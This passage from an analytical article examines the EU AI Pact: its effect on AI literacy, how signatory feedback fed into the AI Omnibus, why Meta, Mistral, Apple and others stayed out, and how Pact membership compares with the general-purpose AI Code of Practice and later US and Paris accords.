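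The Commission saw the most progress in AI literacy, but this is an especially poor test of the Pact's effect. The AI Act's literacy duty has applied to signatories and other companies alike since February 2025, and companies also had a commercial reason to train their staff. According to Lam, participants at the December event discussed London School of Economics research which found that employees using AI tools saved about five hours a week without training and eleven with it.

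There are some signs that the Pact had an effect. The Commission reports that many companies widened their plans or moved faster, often after exchanges with other signatories. Atlassian says that taking part "prompted" it to assess its existing programmes closely. Both had an interest in saying so, but the claims are plausible, and a deadline for a public report can make a company finish work it would otherwise have put off. Large companies most likely did what they already intended to do, but somewhat earlier and with more careful documentation.

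### What the Commission got out of it

The most visible product is a collection of training practices. Two days after the literacy duty began to apply, the AI Office published the first examples from signatories in the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025). The repository has since grown to more than 40 examples from businesses and the public sector, searchable by type of organisation, according to the Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*. The Commission has not evaluated the practices and warns that copying them does not guarantee compliance.

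The webinars also helped the Commission design the AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law, and the website that goes with it.

The signatories' feedback on the cost of complying is more controversial, because the Commission says it contributed to the AI Omnibus. The Commission treats the feedback as useful evidence from practice, and there is a good case for that view. Companies that had tried to map their systems knew which definitions were unclear and which guidance was missing, and they were right to complain that standards were delayed.

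The Pact may instead have given companies one more way to ask for lighter rules, as heise online's remark about self-regulation would suggest. Only companies and a few similar organisations sign pledges, so the feedback on financial burden came from those who bear the costs of the law, not from the people it protects. Consumer groups had to use other routes, such as public consultations. BEUC, an umbrella group of more than 40 national consumer organisations, responded to one with *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Kaspersky commented on the Omnibus proposal and asked for a clearer line between high-risk systems and those used for protection, which would suit a cybersecurity company.

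The Pact was probably a minor channel in either case. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for a regulation mentions the Pact as a form of support for companies but does not list it among the consultations. Those consultations drew 718 responses in spring 2025 and 513 in the autumn, and also included a survey of small firms and many private meetings. Industry was also lobbying openly. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) describes how the trade association had led calls for a simpler AI Act since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations in June 2025.

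The proposal would have dropped the companies' duty to train their staff in AI literacy and left the Commission and the member states to promote it instead. Less than a month later, the Commission named literacy as the area in which signatories had made strong progress, which might suggest keeping the duty. Lawmakers kept it in a weaker form.

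## The companies that did not sign, and their reasons

Meta and the French AI developer Mistral announced in September 2024 that they would not sign the pledges. Apple, X, Anthropic, Nvidia, TikTok and Spotify are also missing from the Commission's list, but none of them appears to have explained why. Press reports have often described both groups as having "rejected" or "snubbed" the Pact.

A company's absence from the list is weak evidence that it refused to sign. Most large businesses in Europe could sign, but only about 250 companies have. Siemens and Bosch, two of Germany's largest engineering groups, are not on the list.

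### Meta's change of position

Meta at first supported the Pact. In June 2023, a month after announcing it, Breton met Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on a tour of American technology companies. According to Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*, Breton said the two were "aligned" on the EU's approach and agreed on measures such as watermarking. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, expressed "support for the objectives of the AI Pact" but said the company needed to study the details. Few details existed because the Commission had not yet opened its call for interest, so Clegg's statement did not commit Meta to anything.

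On 24 September 2024, the day before the signing event, Meta said that it would not sign for the time being, though it might join later. Varghese's *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* quotes a spokesperson who welcomed "harmonised EU rules" and said the company was focusing on complying with the AI Act. A longer version of the statement, in The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*, ends with a warning that the EU could miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation and competition.

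There is a reasonable case for Meta's choice. The AI Act was already in force, and its first binding rules were little more than four months away. As the developer of the Llama models, Meta was probably most affected by the rules for general-purpose AI models, due in August 2025. The pledges did not cover such models, so signing would have meant a public report without bringing Meta any closer to meeting those rules. It would also have given critics another text to cite against the company, without changing its legal duties.

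A shortage of time probably doesn't fully explain Meta's decision not to sign. The core commitments are mostly compliance work that Meta would have to do anyway, and a company of its size could have managed the extra paperwork. Google, Microsoft and Amazon faced similar duties and signed.

Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU's Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) suggested a technical reason. Outside developers can adapt Llama with relatively little control from Meta, which could make it harder for the company to map risks. Open models do pose this difficulty, but it doesn't explain much about Meta's decision, because the mapping pledge covers only the systems that a signatory itself provides or deploys, and only as far as feasible. Google, which also publishes open models, signed the pact.

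Politics probably played a part in Meta's refusal. The company was in open conflict with European regulators that summer. In July it had delayed its next generation of models in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, Bloomberg reported. The Independent connects the refusal with a dispute over Meta's use of personal data to train its models. Meta had paused the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish data protection authority intervened in that dispute. On 19 September, five days before its statement on the Pact, Meta joined other companies, researchers and industry bodies in an open letter criticising EU decisions on data privacy and AI as "fragmented and inconsistent", according to AFP's *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU's decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024). Signing a Commission pledge days later would have weakened that message, though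 Meta has not given this as a reason.

Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories in July 2026, 22 months after saying it might join the Pact. It does not appear to have announced a final decision.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission did not criticise Meta. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier predicted more companies would sign "as time goes on". *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* (Morucci, 2024) reports that, on the day of the signing, the Commission also said the Pact helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. Morucci, however, thought the absence of some companies did "not bode well" for the effectiveness of European standards.

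Regnier was right that the list of signatories would grow, but the best-known companies missing from it in 2024 did not join. The Commission's other argument, that every company must do the work anyway, can also support Meta's position, because a company already doing the work loses little by not signing.

Breton, who had resigned the week before, might have answered more sharply. When Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation in 2023, he wrote that it could run but not hide.

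### Mistral and the companies that gave no reason

Like Meta, Mistral explicitly refused to sign. A spokesperson told Bloomberg of the decision, but the article gives no reason for it. Mistral had criticised the AI Act during the negotiations, arguing that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. That argument does not explain its refusal, because the pledges concern AI systems and their uses.

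When AppleInsider covered the signing, Apple had not said why it stayed out. The site pointed to Apple's quarrel with the Commission over the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. Apple had said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to the EU because of this law, and the EU called the decision a "stunning declaration" of anti-competitive behaviour. The quarrel is a plausible reason for Apple to avoid a Commission ceremony, but no evidence links the two directly. Apple did not object to voluntary promises in general, since it had already accepted a set of AI safeguards in the United States.

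Bustamante describes X, Meta and Apple as companies that were sceptical of the EU's AI rules and decided not to sign. X itself does not seem to have made a public statement. Its departure from the disinformation code suggests that its owner, Elon Musk, placed little value on such schemes, but his AI company, xAI, later signed part of the Code of Practice.

Even less is known about the others:

- **Anthropic**, which develops the Claude models, and **TikTok** appear in The Independent's article as notable absentees, without any comment from either company.
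- **Nvidia**, the chipmaker, had contact with Breton early on. He discussed AI with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the same 2023 tour on which he met Zuckerberg, and Huang spoke afterwards about investing in Europe. Qualcomm and NXP, which also make chips, signed the pledges.
- **Spotify** signed the open letter of 19 September 2024 with Meta. The letter shows that Spotify was unhappy with EU decisions on AI and data, but not that it considered the Pact and turned it down.

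Some of these companies may have decided against signing, while others may never have given the Pact much thought.

### The Pact and the Code of Practice

Meta's better-known refusal came in July 2025, when it declined to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, announced the decision on LinkedIn, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

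Kaplan's second objection has some basis. The Code's safety and security chapter generally calls for developers of the most advanced models to bring in independent evaluators, while the Act requires testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The first objection is harder to accept, because the Code is meant to reduce uncertainty by setting out one accepted way to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance "through other means", which it must work out for itself.

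Neither objection applies well to the Pact, which has no rules for model developers and mostly restates the Act in weaker terms. Some reports nevertheless apply the 2025 arguments to the 2024 Pact. Salman's *Meta Declines European Union's AI Pact* correctly describes the Pact as an interim measure before the AI Act, but gives overreach and harm to innovation as Meta's reasons for refusing it. Meta's statement on the Pact contained no objection to the pledges. Readers of the article would conclude that Meta found the Pact too strict, but there is no good evidence for this.

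Bustamante makes a different mistake by saying that signatories must prohibit certain biometric systems and respect copyright in training data. The AI Act requires this, but the pledges do not. Her version makes it look as if the companies that did not sign were refusing to give up practices that the Act forbids to everyone.

The table compares the Pact's list from July 2026 with the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in September 2026.

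| AI developer | AI Pact | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed |
| IBM | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Signed | Signed |
| Aleph Alpha | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Not signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Not signed | Signed |
| Black Forest Labs | Not signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Safety and Security chapter only |
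| Meta | Not signed | Not signed |
| Apple | Not signed | Not signed |
| Nvidia | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |

xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, which the remaining two chapters cover.

Of the 21 companies that signed the whole Code, twelve are not on the Pact's list. Anthropic and Mistral, for example, signed the Code even though it is more demanding than the Pact, so hostility to EU rules is a poor explanation for their absence from the list. They may have seen more value in a code that helps them meet a legal duty. Meta, by contrast, openly declined both.

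### Meta's record on other voluntary pledges

Meta does not object to voluntary pledges as such. On 29 September 2026, Zuckerberg signed an accord on AI safety at the White House with President Donald Trump and the leaders of other AI companies. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces the idea for the accord to Zuckerberg, and Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that he circulated the draft before the meeting.

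The accord's signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee of each company's board to review the results, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord sets no penalties or timetable, and Trump called it "morally binding". On paper it is still stricter than the Pact in one respect, because the Pact provides for no outside check. This makes it unlikely that Meta stayed out because the Pact's pledges were too demanding.

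Meta probably cares more about who writes a pledge and what it leads to. Zuckerberg drafted the accord himself, and it mentions legislation only as something that might make sense later, whereas the Commission wrote the Pact to prepare companies for a law that already existed. But the accord came two years later, under a different government and amid much greater public concern about AI, so it is only indirect evidence about Meta's thinking in 2024.

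Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord in Washington but not the EU Pact. Microsoft and Amazon, both signatories of the Pact, had representatives at the White House lunch but did not sign the accord.

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that Meta did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Microsoft, and leaves the text open to others. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that neither Meta nor Google had signed.

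The Paris text gives governments a larger role than the accord does. In the version the Dutch government published, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Meta's choices in September and November would fit a preference for self-regulation over government supervision. But Google made the same two choices after signing both the Pact and the Code, so they are weak evidence of such a preference.

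### What staying out cost

Companies that did not sign the Pact faced no legal consequences and could still attend the AI Office's webinars. The European Commission also offers workshops for companies, but as part of the pledge scheme.

The likely harm from not signing was to a company's reputation. Ceyhun Pehlivan, a technology lawyer at Linklaters in Madrid, told Bloomberg that signatories would build trust with customers, investors and regulators, while companies that did not sign might face peer pressure and "risk being singled out". Journalists singled out Meta and Apple in September 2024, but there is no sign that this lasted or that either company lost business over it. Other companies that did not sign, such as Spotify and Nvidia, attracted much less attention.

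The AI Act applies equally to companies inside and outside the Pact. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The first enforcement activity came in autumn 2026, when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. OpenAI had signed the Pact and Anthropic had not.

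Staying out of the Code may hurt a company more than staying out of the Pact. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the Code's signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Nobody seems to have made that accusation about the Pact, probably because a company could ignore it with almost no consequences.
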